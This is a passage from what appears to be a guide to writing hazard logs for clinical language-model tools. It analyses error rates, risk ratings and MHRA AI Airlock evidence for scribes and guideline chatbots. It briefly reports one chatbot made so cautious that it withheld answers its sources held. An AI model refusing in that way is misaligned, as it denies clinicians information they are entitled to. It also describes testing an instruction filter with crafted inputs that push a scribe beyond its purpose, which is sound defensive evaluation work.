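Separating causes from effects matters because each cause has its own rate and needs its own control, while the severity rating applies to the effect. In the false diagnosis that Fortune reported, the hazard was a record containing a disease the patient did not have. It had two causes: the AI tool wrote the diagnosis, and the practice did not correct it before saving. A log entry reading only "AI misdiagnosis" would omit the second cause.

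The illustrative table below gives one hazard for each of five kinds of error that belong in a scribe's log.

| Kind of error | Example of a hazard | Possible causes | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | The letter lists a medicine that nobody mentioned | The model fills an empty heading in the template | The GP prescribes from a wrong medicines list |
| Omission | The note leaves out a penicillin allergy | The prompt demands brevity; the audio is poor | The patient receives penicillin |
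| Wrong attribution | The note gives the patient a relative's history of stroke | The software confuses two speakers | The patient starts an unnecessary drug |
| Lost negation | "No chest pain" becomes "chest pain" | The software drops a short word | The patient has needless tests |
| Unsafe certainty | "This could be gout" becomes "gout" | The model drops the doctor's hedge | The next doctor does not look for an infected joint |

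The Next Web described an AI scribe that lost a negation when it dropped "null" from "null demyelination". NHS England warns that a product may show unsafe certainty by mistaking a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. It also tells buyers to ask whether users can correct a transcript that assigns words to the wrong speaker.

Published hazard logs for language model products are hard to find, so a team writing one has few examples to work from. NHS England's guidance lists missing critical information, incorrect information or context, and delayed outputs as clinical hazards. It lists output errors, downtime, failed integration and lost data as technical risks. These lists provide useful headings but no causes, ratings or error rates. In January 2026, NHS England expected to publish template hazard logs and safety cases early that year. By May, NHS England's *Adopting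 ambient scribing products in health and care settings* gave the timing for examples as "throughout 2026 and 2027". NHS organisations can consult each supplier's evidence in the national supplier registry, but NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete.

### Measuring how often a model gets a note wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, show how a manufacturer can get numbers for the likelihood column. They all worked for Tortus AI, which makes an ambient scribe called TORTUS. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultation transcripts, mostly from a public set of mock GP appointments. In nearly all the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a note from each transcript.

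The company recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two of them compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked clinically relevant transcript sentences missing from the note as omissions. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

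| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The last row comes from dividing by the 450 notes. The notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination because omissions are so much more common, even though, as Asgari and colleagues stress, a single hallucination is much more likely than a single omission to be major. The two percentages also have different denominators. The 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, many of which are small talk or repetition that don't belong in a note, so it understates the share of relevant sentences that were omitted.

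Of the hallucinations, 43% were pure fabrications, 30% were negations that contradicted a clinical fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% supplied a cause that nobody had stated. Because these figures include negations, a team that logs lost negations separately has to avoid counting them twice. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, where colleagues look for instructions.

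For a hazard log, the most useful finding is how far the rates moved when the company changed the prompt or the steps around it. These three experiments used the same model:

| Experiment | What the model had to do | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Follow a structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Follow a revised prompt with stricter style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
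| 5 | Extract a list of facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

Extracting the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations as experiment 3, even though it seems like a sensible precaution. In another series, major omissions fell from 61 to none after the company rewrote the prompt for notes in a fixed data format. A likelihood rating therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and template, and the log should identify all three.

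This also makes the headline hallucination rate of 1.47% hard to use. It is an average over 18 set-ups. One of these, the fact-extraction method, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and the company rejected it. The average also appears to include notes that clinicians wrote for comparison, which had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes.

Asgari and colleagues rated the risk of errors using the severity classes and likelihood wording of the clinical risk matrix, and added percentages to the likelihood categories. Very low means that fewer than 1% of notes contain the error, Medium covers 10% to 60%, and Very high means more than 90%. That leaves 1% to 10% for Low and 60% to 90% for High. The percentages improve on "possible" and "could occur", although an error in one note out of ten gets the same category as an error in every second note. They also measure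 how often the error occurs, rather than how often it harms a patient. On its website, TORTUS describes this as a worst case in which no clinician reviews or corrects the note.

A set of 25 notes is too small for this scale. One error in 25 notes is 4%, so an experiment that finds even one error cannot be rated Very low. The paper's conversion table wrongly equates 0.5 errors in 25 notes with 1%, when the correct figure is 2%.

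The counting method is now much more useful than the rates, which are weak evidence about products on sale in late 2026. The experiments used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. They started from finished transcripts, so they left out errors in speech recognition, the stage where accents cause most of their problems. They also fixed the temperature at zero, which keeps variation between runs low.

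Other studies measure errors in different ways. According to Medical Economics (2026), 31 physicians generated 7,545 notes with a scribe in the summer of 2024. Physicians checked 356 of these notes and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% free of significant errors. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 UK GPs, 141 respondents used a scribe. Of those users, 32% reported errors often or always, including 14% who reported errors with significant to critical implications. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates between 1.47% and 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. *The 10% nobody is counting*, an opinion piece in The Medical Republic, criticises the public material from a major UK scribe trial for lacking a structured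 breakdown of errors by type, frequency or clinical risk.

One source gives errors per sentence, another per note and a third per doctor, and the choice of unit determines the risk rating.

### One error rate, three risk ratings

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a scribe writes notes of 40 statements each, and that the consultation supports 98.9% of them. That is the precision TORTUS reached in live use in the AI Airlock, the MHRA's sandbox for testing how device rules work for AI products. If errors are independent of one another, the share of notes with at least one unsupported statement is

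$$1 - 0.989^{40} \approx 0.36$$

Even with a high rate of support per statement, about 36% of notes therefore contain at least one unsupported statement. If the rate rises to 99.8%, the share of such notes falls to about 8%.

Most unsupported statements do no harm. Assume that 5% of the affected notes contain a clinically significant error, and that reviewers miss 20% of those. The share of notes that enter the record with a significant error is then

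$$0.36 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 \approx 0.0036$$

or about 3.6 notes in every 1,000. The next table rates this at Major severity, which covers the death or permanent disability of one patient, and uses the likelihood percentages of Asgari and colleagues. It assumes that a clinician writes 100 notes a week and a hospital 200,000 a year.

| Unit | Chance of at least one missed significant error | Likelihood | Risk rating |
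| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One note | 0.36% | Very low | 2 |
| One clinician's week | 30% | Medium | 3 |
| One hospital's year | Practically certain, with about 715 expected | Very high | 5 |

The same scribe can be rated tolerable, undesirable or unacceptable, depending on how the team counts. Moving from 98.9% to 99.8% cuts missed errors nearly fivefold, to roughly 0.8 per 1,000 notes, but changes none of the three ratings. When the team counts over a clinician's week, the likelihood drops from Medium to Low, but both likelihoods score 3 in the matrix at Major severity.

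Even if only one in 100 missed errors kills or disables someone, the hospital can expect about seven such cases a year, so the yearly likelihood stays at Very high.

The rating also depends heavily on the assumptions. In the evaluation that Medical Economics reported, 5.3% of notes had a significant error of some kind, compared with 1.8% in this example before review. If reviewers missed a fifth of those, just over 1% of notes would enter the record with a significant error, and the per-note rating would rise from 2 to 3. Real errors may also cluster. If they came in groups of four, the same average error rate would affect only about 11% of notes, but each of those notes would be much worse.

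An average can also hide a group of patients whom the scribe serves badly. If 99.2% of statements are supported for nine-tenths of patients and 96.2% for the rest, perhaps because of an accent, the overall rate is 98.9%. About 27% of the majority's notes would then contain an unsupported statement, compared with 79% of the minority's. A log with a single likelihood would not show this difference, so a team with reason to suspect one should rate the groups separately.

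The clinical matrix, which also appears in the safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, does not make clear which unit to use. Matrices from other fields and other parts of the NHS are more definite. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives "likely to occur once per year on one site" as an example likelihood band. One NHS trust's general matrix, RDaSH's *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), recommends scoring by frequency wherever staff can identify one, and notes that some organisations use probability for time-limited risks.

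A rating per note ignores how many patients the hospital treats, and a rating per hospital year puts almost any common activity in the top category, including ordinary note-taking. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. A sensible entry would probably give the rate per note, the yearly number of notes and the expected number of harmed patients, along with the same figures for the notes that the scribe replaces. The figures for the replaced notes are the hardest to get. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

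### How many clean tests are enough

A team that wants to write "Very low" needs evidence, and a clean test run proves less than people tend to expect. Suppose that testers check $n$ notes and find no failures. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, and the testers may have been lucky. The highest rate that would give a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

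Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three states that if there are no failures in $n$ tests, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

In the Asgari study, the best prompt for structured notes produced no major omissions in 25 notes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% of notes, which counts as Medium on the study's scale. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests in the AI Airlock. This is much stronger evidence, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%.

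Large tests are expensive because doctors have to read the notes. Asgari and colleagues paid two doctors £5 each per note, so 30,000 notes would cost about £300,000, excluding the cost of a senior clinician to settle disagreements. If the doctors missed a fifth of the failures, the team would need 37,500 notes for the same assurance.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 25 mock consultations 1,200 times would give 30,000 results but show very little about other patients. The bound for any group of patients depends only on the notes from that group. If 2% of the test patients have a particular speech disorder, only 600 of 30,000 clean notes are from them, and the bound for them is 0.5%, fifty times weaker than the overall figure.

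Testers could fully check the dose block in the prescribing example by trying every weight band. Testing a language model before release can rule out common errors, but hardly ever rare and serious ones. A team that rates the likelihood of such an error as Very low before go-live is relying mostly on judgement, and should record that in the log.

### What the Airlock workshop agreed

The remaining question is what error rate would be acceptable. The MHRA invited people from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators to discuss hallucinations at a virtual AI Airlock workshop on 28 February 2025. That October, it published *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* as a record of the discussion, not as formal policy.

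The participants agreed that hallucinations pose significant risks, especially in diagnosis and emergency care, and that their severity depends on the text's subject and where people will use it. For example, an error in a document for a large meeting spreads further than one in a private note. The participants found ISO 14971 a useful foundation but wanted extra guidance for language models, covering the severity and frequency of hallucinations and whether they affect care.

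They also pointed out that current risk frameworks ignore how easily a user can detect a hallucination. This seems to be one of the workshop's better points. A doctor will probably notice an invented amputation, while a plausible change of dose may stay in the record for years. Even if the two errors had the same severity and frequency, the second would be more dangerous.

The workshop made less progress on thresholds. Participants said it was important to define limits for acceptable hallucination, and suggested that manufacturers could set one before approval, such as a percentage rate, and monitor it afterwards. The report does not give a figure or specify the denominator. In the worked example, the scribe has an error in 1.1% of its statements and in 36% of its notes, so it would pass a 5% limit applied to statements but fail one applied to notes. The participants concluded that numbers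 should support expert judgement and not replace it, which is reasonable but leaves a safety officer without a criterion to enter in the plan.

Some participants, though not the whole group, proposed sorting uses into three tiers. "No-go areas" would be too dangerous for a language model to work in without human oversight. "Caution zones" would include clinical documentation and summaries, under close supervision. "Safe zones" would cover administrative support, help with research and patient engagement. Patient engagement is a surprising choice for a safe zone, because patients are often less able than clinicians to notice a wrong answer. These participants put summarising at moderate risk seventeen months before the MHRA confirmed that a scribe which only summarises is not a medical device. Both positions can be right, but the moderate risk then has to be managed largely through the hazard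 logs.

The participants also debated omissions, using SmartGuideline as the case study. In 80 tests, the general-purpose model GPT-4o gave six major hallucinations (7.5%) and no omissions. SmartGuideline's 333 tests produced no major hallucinations but 35 omissions (10.5%), which were responses saying it lacked information that was in its sources. Its developers had made it too cautious, which they later worked to correct. The workshop heard that some omissions may be at least as harmful as hallucinations, especially when clinicians do not know that anything is missing. SmartGuideline's users could see that it had given no answer, but a scribe that leaves out an allergy gives no sign of the omission. Limiting only hallucinations would therefore favour products that omit information.

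The argument about thresholds continued in the Airlock's second phase, which ended in March 2026. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), some expert advisers thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription, and that the severity of an error often becomes clear only afterwards. The discussion led to a proposal to combine the frequency and severity of errors instead of using a single precision score. Stakeholders wanted the result in a table consistent with the DCB and ISO standards. Such a table would help only if it also specified the unit in which teams count errors.

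## Technical controls on what the model writes

A team has to reduce a language model's errors, starting with safer design, which ISO 14971 ranks above protective measures and warnings. Safer design gives the model fewer opportunities for error, for instance by supplying the text it must work from or by leaving calculations to ordinary program code. Protective measures are guardrails that check the model's inputs or outputs. Warnings include disclaimers, on-screen reminders and training.

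This ranking suits a prescribing system better than a language model. Removing a default dose makes one kind of error impossible, but most design changes to a language model only make errors rarer, because the model may depart from its sources or instructions on any run. A team therefore has to measure how much a design change reduces errors, as it would for a guardrail, and can't give it much credit just for being a design change.

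Some of the most detailed public measurements come from the AI Airlock, where companies tested their own products. In the second phase, the MHRA helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA acknowledges in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) that it did not have access to the test datasets in the pilot phase.

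### Restricting the model to approved sources

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions using retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a curated database for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes an answer from them and cites the originals. A chatbot without access to documents answers from patterns it learned in training. SmartGuideline's database contains material from NICE, which publishes national clinical guidelines, and a selection of medicines from the British National Formulary, a standard drug reference.

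In February 2025, AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o. Licensed UK doctors put randomly assigned questions to one of the two systems without knowing which. The questions were drawn from NICE guidance or the formulary. Human evaluators then assessed 436 answers from each system.

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers assessed | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
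| Omissions (no answer given) | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

By the rule of three, SmartGuideline's true hallucination rate could be as high as about 0.7%, but the difference between the systems is much too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from retrieval, because AutoMedica also gave SmartGuideline strict safety rules. The questions also favoured SmartGuideline, since they came from the same publications as its database. Hospital doctors will also ask about matters national guidance doesn't cover, and clinicians told AutoMedica that the tool would need local hospital guidance to be truly useful.

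Retrieval does not always prevent hallucinations. OncoFlow, another product in the pilot, matches cancer patients' details to treatment guidelines. It also used retrieval but had a hallucination rate of 3.4%. Its developers found that it tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

The strict rules led to the 35 omissions in the early version that the hallucination workshop discussed. The MHRA's pilot report gives 413 tests of that version instead of the workshop's 333, probably because it includes the 80 GPT-4o tests. The later version had far fewer of these failures but was still sensitive to wording. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

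AutoMedica also tested for nondeterminism by submitting each of 1,000 questions ten times and comparing the answers. The answers varied in wording but mostly agreed in meaning. Scores for shared words and phrases were 0.58 and 0.69, where 1 means identical text, while two measures of similarity in meaning gave 94% and 97%. The MHRA's summary calls the outputs "deterministic", which these scores contradict.

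An average similarity of 97% is weak evidence of safety for a hazard log, because two answers that differ only in the word "not", or in one digit of a dose, can score as nearly identical. It would be more useful to count how many of the 1,000 questions produced clinically different answers across ten attempts. Consistency is also not evidence of accuracy, since a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

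AutoMedica then converted its results into risk scores by multiplying likelihood by severity. GPT-4o scored 9, or high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2, or low risk. But AutoMedica gave GPT-4o's hallucinations a severity of 3 and SmartGuideline's the lowest severity, because the test had found none. That confuses how often an error happens with how much harm it does. An invented dose is just as dangerous when it is rare, like the overdose in the prescribing example. With severity held at 3, SmartGuideline's hallucination hazard would score 3 instead of 1, which is still low but no longer trivial.

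### Checking each statement against the transcript

A scribe's notes can't come from a library of approved answers, because they have to record what people said in the consultation. Its manufacturer can instead compare the finished note with what was said. Tortus AI tested such a check on its scribe, TORTUS, in the Airlock's second phase, which began in April 2025.

TORTUS first transcribes the audio. The clinician can type in extra information, which a filter screens for instructions outside the product's purpose. A language model then drafts a note from the transcript and the typed text. A component called the Shell compares the draft with both sources and flags anything they do not support. It deletes or rewrites the flagged text, and checks each rewrite before including it. TORTUS then produces the note or letter in the user's chosen template, and the clinician must review it before saving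 it to the record.

To measure the result, Tortus AI's software splits each note into short pieces of text, or chunks, and calculates the note's precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{chunks that the transcript or typed text supports}}{\text{all chunks in the note}}$$

The company also measured how often TORTUS drifted outside its intended purpose, which is to document consultations and not to guide decisions. For each unsupported chunk, the company used another language model, GPT-5.2, to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the chunk would lead to a new or changed diagnosis, whether it would lead to a change in medication, and whether it could plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way. A single "yes" put the chunk out of scope, and a note with any out-of-scope chunk counted as drifting.

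The simulated test used 100 consultations from a collection that was mostly public mock consultations. Tortus AI ran them with the Shell and the instruction filter each switched on and off, and with three kinds of typed text it had written to push the model outside its normal behaviour.

For the real-world test, the company processed live consultations in a parallel "shadow" system, which did not affect the notes clinicians received or store or reveal patient data. The company again switched each control on and off, and recorded whether the clinician had typed anything. The sample was 580 consultations for drift and 1,745 for precision.

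| Controls switched on | Simulated: out-of-scope chunks | Simulated: notes affected | Simulated: precision | Real: out-of-scope chunks | Real: notes affected | Real: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2.2% | 56% | 0.979 | 2.9% | 39% | 0.970 |
| Filter only | 1.7% | 42% | 0.984 | 2.8% | 30% | 0.971 |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 13% | 0.997 | 1.1% | 17% | 0.990 |
| Both | 0.3% | 10% | 0.998 | 1.2% | 20% | 0.989 |

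Tortus AI's text gives the real-world chunk rate with both controls on as 1.3%, slightly above the 1.2% in its results table.

The Shell clearly reduces unsupported text, but less so in real consultations than in simulated ones. With both controls on, unsupported text fell from 2.1% to 0.2% in simulation, a cut of about 90%. In real use it fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a cut of a little under two-thirds. A manufacturer that tested only on simulated consultations would have greatly overstated the benefit. Real notes also varied much more in their starting quality, which Tortus AI attributes to differences in audio, transcripts, templates and what users typed.

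The company also reports that the Shell multiplied the odds associated with the precision score by 5.35 in real use. This figure comes from a statistical model of whole-note scores, so it doesn't apply to single statements. A rise in mean precision from 0.970 to 0.990 multiplies the odds for a single statement by only about three. Many notes have perfect scores, which the statistical model cannot handle directly, so the 5.35 figure depends heavily on the near-perfect value that Tortus AI substituted for them.

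### How 1.3% of chunks becomes 20% of notes

The two real-world drift rates, 1.3% and 20%, look incompatible but describe the same notes, because a single out-of-scope chunk makes the whole note count. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier worked example. Tortus AI does not publish the number of chunks per note, but if chunks fail independently, about 17 per note would fit the real-world results:

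$$1-(1-0.029)^{17} \approx 0.39 \qquad 1-(1-0.013)^{17} \approx 0.20$$

The first figure is the share without controls, and the second is the share with both controls. The earlier example gave 36% at the same precision because it assumed 40 statements per note.

The simulated results are consistent with about 36 chunks per note. Tortus AI attributes the higher share of affected notes in simulation (56% against 39%) to the instructions it had inserted into every consultation. That may be part of the explanation, but the simulated notes had fewer out-of-scope chunks on average, so they were probably also longer or had more evenly spread errors.

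The share of notes is more useful for a hazard log than the share of chunks, because clinicians sign whole notes. At the hospital in the earlier example, which produces 200,000 notes a year, 20% would be 40,000 notes. Tortus AI itself says that the remaining drift is significant across thousands of consultations.

### What the drift measure captures

Drift was about as common as unsupported text, even though the judge checked only unsupported chunks for it. Without controls, 3.0% of real text was unsupported and 2.9% was out of scope. With both controls, the figures were 1.1% and 1.2%. Rounding and the different samples could explain why the out-of-scope figure is higher in the second pair, but the judge must have answered "yes" for nearly every chunk. By comparison, the doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues rated only 44% of hallucinations as major.

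The third question is probably responsible, because almost any false statement in a medical note could affect some decision. In simulation with both controls on, the judge found a risk to diagnosis in 0.3% of notes, a risk to prescribing in 1%, and "other" risks in 12%. The last figure is inconsistent with the finding that only 10% of notes had drift of any kind, so at least one of the two is wrong.

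Tortus AI gives examples of the errors the judge caught. One note included advice to seek medical attention if symptoms got worse, although nobody had given that advice. The advice is sensible, but a colleague reading the note may assume that the patient knows what to watch for. Another note included a history of desk work with no known exposure to asbestos, which nobody had established. That could make a doctor less likely to consider a work-related lung disease.

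Both are hallucinations that could do harm, but neither seems to amount to diagnosis. Tortus AI still concludes that drift can move a scribe into "Class IIa functional territory". This goes further than its data support, and under the MHRA's scribe guidance a hallucination is an error that does not by itself give a product a new purpose. The MHRA is more careful in its own programme report, which in one place calls the 39% "some evidence of possible out-of-scope outputs". The result is still important as a measure of safety, because without a check about two in five real notes contained unsupported text that might affect care.

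Another difficulty with using a language model as the judge is that its answers may differ from clinicians'. Tortus AI had hoped that clinicians would apply a checklist to a set of notes, which would have provided a human standard for the measure. It used a model instead, partly for lack of time, and reports no comparison between the model's answers and clinicians'. The MHRA's pilot, in which Philips used a language model to score summaries of radiology reports, gives some indication of the likely gap. Two radiologists reviewed the model's scores for whether each summary stuck to the findings, and agreed with 109 of 140.

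The Shell and the precision score also apply almost the same test, since both check whether the sources support the text. If both misread a sentence in the same way, the error will stay in the note and the score will still improve. Participants in the pilot's workshops warned against relying on AI to check other AI for this sort of reason. The remedy, which is fairly simple but expensive, is for clinicians to read a sample of the notes.

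Even a perfect check of this kind would miss two of the errors in the scribe's hazard log. If the speech software mishears a drug name, the transcript contains the wrong drug and supports the wrong note. The check would also miss omissions, because a note consisting of one correct sentence has a precision of 1, whatever it leaves out. The Shell deletes text that it classifies as unsupported, and some of that text may be true, so it could even cause omissions. TORTUS also calculates recall, which should measure how much of the source reaches the note, but the company reported only precision from the Airlock. It is therefore unknown how many correct statements the Shell removed.

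### Filtering what users type

Errors can also arise when a user types text that asks the scribe for something outside its purpose, whether or not they intend to misuse it. The instruction filter limits how far such text can change the style and structure of the note, and gives each entry a category and a risk rating for the company to monitor.

The filter significantly reduced drift and improved precision in simulation, where every consultation contained text designed to cause trouble, but it had no significant effect on either in real use. Tortus AI attributes this to real users rarely trying to manipulate the product, which seems right. Only 87 of the 580 consultations in the drift sample contained any typed text, so the filter had nothing to act on in the other 85%. The real-world test therefore provides little evidence of how well the filter works when somebody misuses the box.

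The small number of typed entries also casts doubt on one result. With the filter on and the Shell off, the share of real notes with drift fell from 39% to 30%, a drop of about 52 notes. To cause that drop, the filter would have had to clean up more than half of the 87 notes it could affect. More likely, much of the change came from differences between runs in how the model wrote up the same consultation or how the judge assessed it. If so, the per-note figures may be uncertain by several percentage points, and the difference between 17% and 20% with the Shell on is probably not meaningful.

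Real notes had fewer unsupported statements when the clinician had typed something. The typed text may have given the model better information, but it also gives the checking software another source that can support a statement. Tortus AI considers this second effect the likely reason for the fall in drift.

A safety case can still list the filter as a control against rare misuse, with the simulated results as evidence, but it should not list the filter as a control against everyday errors.

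### Low-risk features that add up

Controls on single statements cannot deal with a risk that comes from a combination of features. Numan, a digital healthcare company, took this problem to the Airlock. Its app includes Nu, an AI coach for patients on a weight loss programme. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, not a medical device. For a workshop on 5 February 2026, Numan described four versions of Nu, each with more data than the last.

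| Version | Information Nu would use | Example of a reply | Numan's expected status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing about the patient's health | A short daily walk can help general wellbeing | Not a device |
| 2 | Weight, steps, sleep and diet | The patient's step count has been steadier this week | Not a device |
| 3 | Also blood tests and blood pressure, reviewed by a clinician | A blood sugar marker has risen slightly, and moving after meals may help | Class I |
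| 4 | Also past conversations and trends, with little human checking | The patient mentioned high blood pressure last week, so a gentle workout would be better | Class IIa |

Participants were comfortable with general advice on diet and exercise, but much less so when Nu explained a patient's own blood results. Memory of past conversations added to their concern because it began to resemble monitoring. Personalisation alone did not determine whether the product looked like a medical device. According to the MHRA, a combination of features that were each low-risk made it look like one. A manufacturer that assesses each new feature separately could therefore approve them all and end up with a product it would not have approved as a whole. The MHRA recommends periodic reviews of how the features interact.

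The workshop did not find a precise boundary. Participants discussed whether telling a patient that their iron is low differs from telling them that they have an iron deficiency, and noted that even the milder statement becomes more medical when Nu also suggests taking supplements. Most of the products they judged existed only as descriptions. Numan had built a prototype, but technical problems prevented a demonstration, so the workshop provides evidence of how experts reason but does not show how Nu behaves.

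Numan's list of risks gives a "very high" severity rating to Nu recommending gentler exercise based on a stored memory that a patient has high blood pressure, and proposes that a safety system called Aegis should block such replies. Yet Numan's materials also include almost exactly that reply as an example of what version 4 would write. The contradiction is understandable, because the reply is good advice. Blocking it would keep Nu further from clinical judgement, but a patient with high blood pressure might then get the same strenuous workout as everyone else. A guardrail that keeps a product within its intended purpose can therefore create a clinical hazard, which the team should assess separately.

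Some of Numan's other proposals are closer to safer design. Ordinary software would do all the arithmetic, and the model would only describe the results. The software would also classify weight changes as gain, loss or plateau before passing them to the model, which leaves less for the model to misinterpret. Simple checks could then confirm that every number in the reply matches the calculation. Testers can verify these parts much as they verified the dose block, so it makes sense to move as much work as possible out of the language model.

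### What a safety case can claim

In TORTUS's own test on real consultations, checking notes against their sources removed most of the unsupported text. This result justifies having the control, but not rating the residual risk as low. The Shell roughly halves the share of notes with an error, from 39% to 20%, but both figures count as Medium on the likelihood scale that Asgari and colleagues used.

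A team could reasonably argue that much of the remaining text is harmless and that it should rate only clinically important errors. It would need other evidence for this, because the drift measure hardly separates those errors from harmless text. The most direct evidence would come from clinicians reading a sample of real notes produced with the Shell on and off, along with the text that the Shell deleted. The log should also include the control's own failures, such as deleting a genuine allergy or rewriting a correct dose.

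SmartGuideline's evidence supports a stronger claim because people assessed 436 of its answers and found no hallucinations. The claim applies only to the version AutoMedica tested and the kinds of questions it asked, and the safety case should state both limits.

A disclaimer justifies a much smaller reduction in the risk rating, because it does not change what the model writes. A note labelled "AI-generated content may contain errors" still contains the false asbestos history. A team should therefore not lower the likelihood that the hazard log gives for an error because of a warning. The team can claim, at most, that the warning makes an error less likely to cause harm, and only if there is evidence that users act on it.

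Participants in the February workshop considered simple disclaimers insufficient to limit a product's purpose, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. They treated disclaimers as meaningful signals when discussing wording in general, but gave more weight to what a product did when they had a concrete example in front of them. They preferred technical limits, such as confining replies to approved uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in products for non-clinical use. However, they thought overly strict limits might lead patients to use general-purpose chatbots that have none.

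Softer wording in the output is not a dependable solution either. Participants felt that "You have this disease" suggested a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" did not. But the MHRA points out in the same report that, for products used by the public, an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis. A guardrail that only adds "may" could leave both the legal position and the patient's behaviour unchanged.

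Specific warnings are more useful than general ones. A doctor who is told that the software checks for invented statements but not for omissions knows to look for omissions, but still has to compare the note with what they remember of the consultation.

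## Clinician review as a safety control

In most hazard logs for these products, the last control is a clinician who checks the draft before saving it. Tortus AI writes in its case study for the MHRA that detecting hallucinations "largely relies on compulsory user review". Whether the MHRA counts a product as a medical device also depends on that check. In their July 2026 letter, NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to check a computer's output too little because it is usually right.

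When a hazard log lists "the clinician checks the note" as a control, the residual risk depends on the share of errors that clinicians catch. Few measurements of that share exist.

### What the reviewer has to do

The clinician reviewing a note has to notice any error, correct it and save the corrected version. Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. An invented sentence is on the screen to be checked, but to find an omission the clinician has to reconstruct the consultation from memory and work out what the note lacks. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that this brings back part of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. It adds that automation bias may make omissions even harder to spot than visible mistakes.

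Plausible inventions are also hard to spot. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a test on simulated GP records, one AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for raising the dose of a diabetes drug. But the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worsening. The clinician rating the summary found the error by checking the full record. A clinician using an AI scribe could check the transcript in the same way, if the product keeps one, but reading every transcript would take up much of the time the scribe saves.

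Even ordinary editing takes time. *For the record*, a narrative review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, the clinician in the earlier worked example, who writes 100 notes a week, would spend seven and a half hours a week editing. A hospital that has bought a scribe to free up appointments will probably want clinicians to edit faster.

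Language models also have trouble with omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to score 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair differed by one error, which was either an omitted fact or an addition or alteration. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

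Rewording the judge's instructions did not help much. Having the software list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two such methods found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section lacked a finding that the doctor's conclusion still relied on.

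These results are not evidence about doctors. Based on research on human reviewers, Fox and colleagues think the blind spot is characteristic of machine judges, not of review in general. But the remedy may well help doctors too. "Are the allergies here?" is an easier question than "Is anything missing?", so a short checklist for each type of consultation seems easy to try.

### How many errors clinicians catch

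The most direct experiment is a small one by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026). In *CARE*, they developed software that flags unsupported sentences in a medical summary and source sentences the summary seems to have missed. Three clinicians then carried out 75 reviews, some with these flags and some without.

| Measure | Share of omissions |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians found without flags | 50.4% |
| Clinicians found themselves, with flags available | 60.3% |
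| Clinicians found or software flagged | 79.0% |

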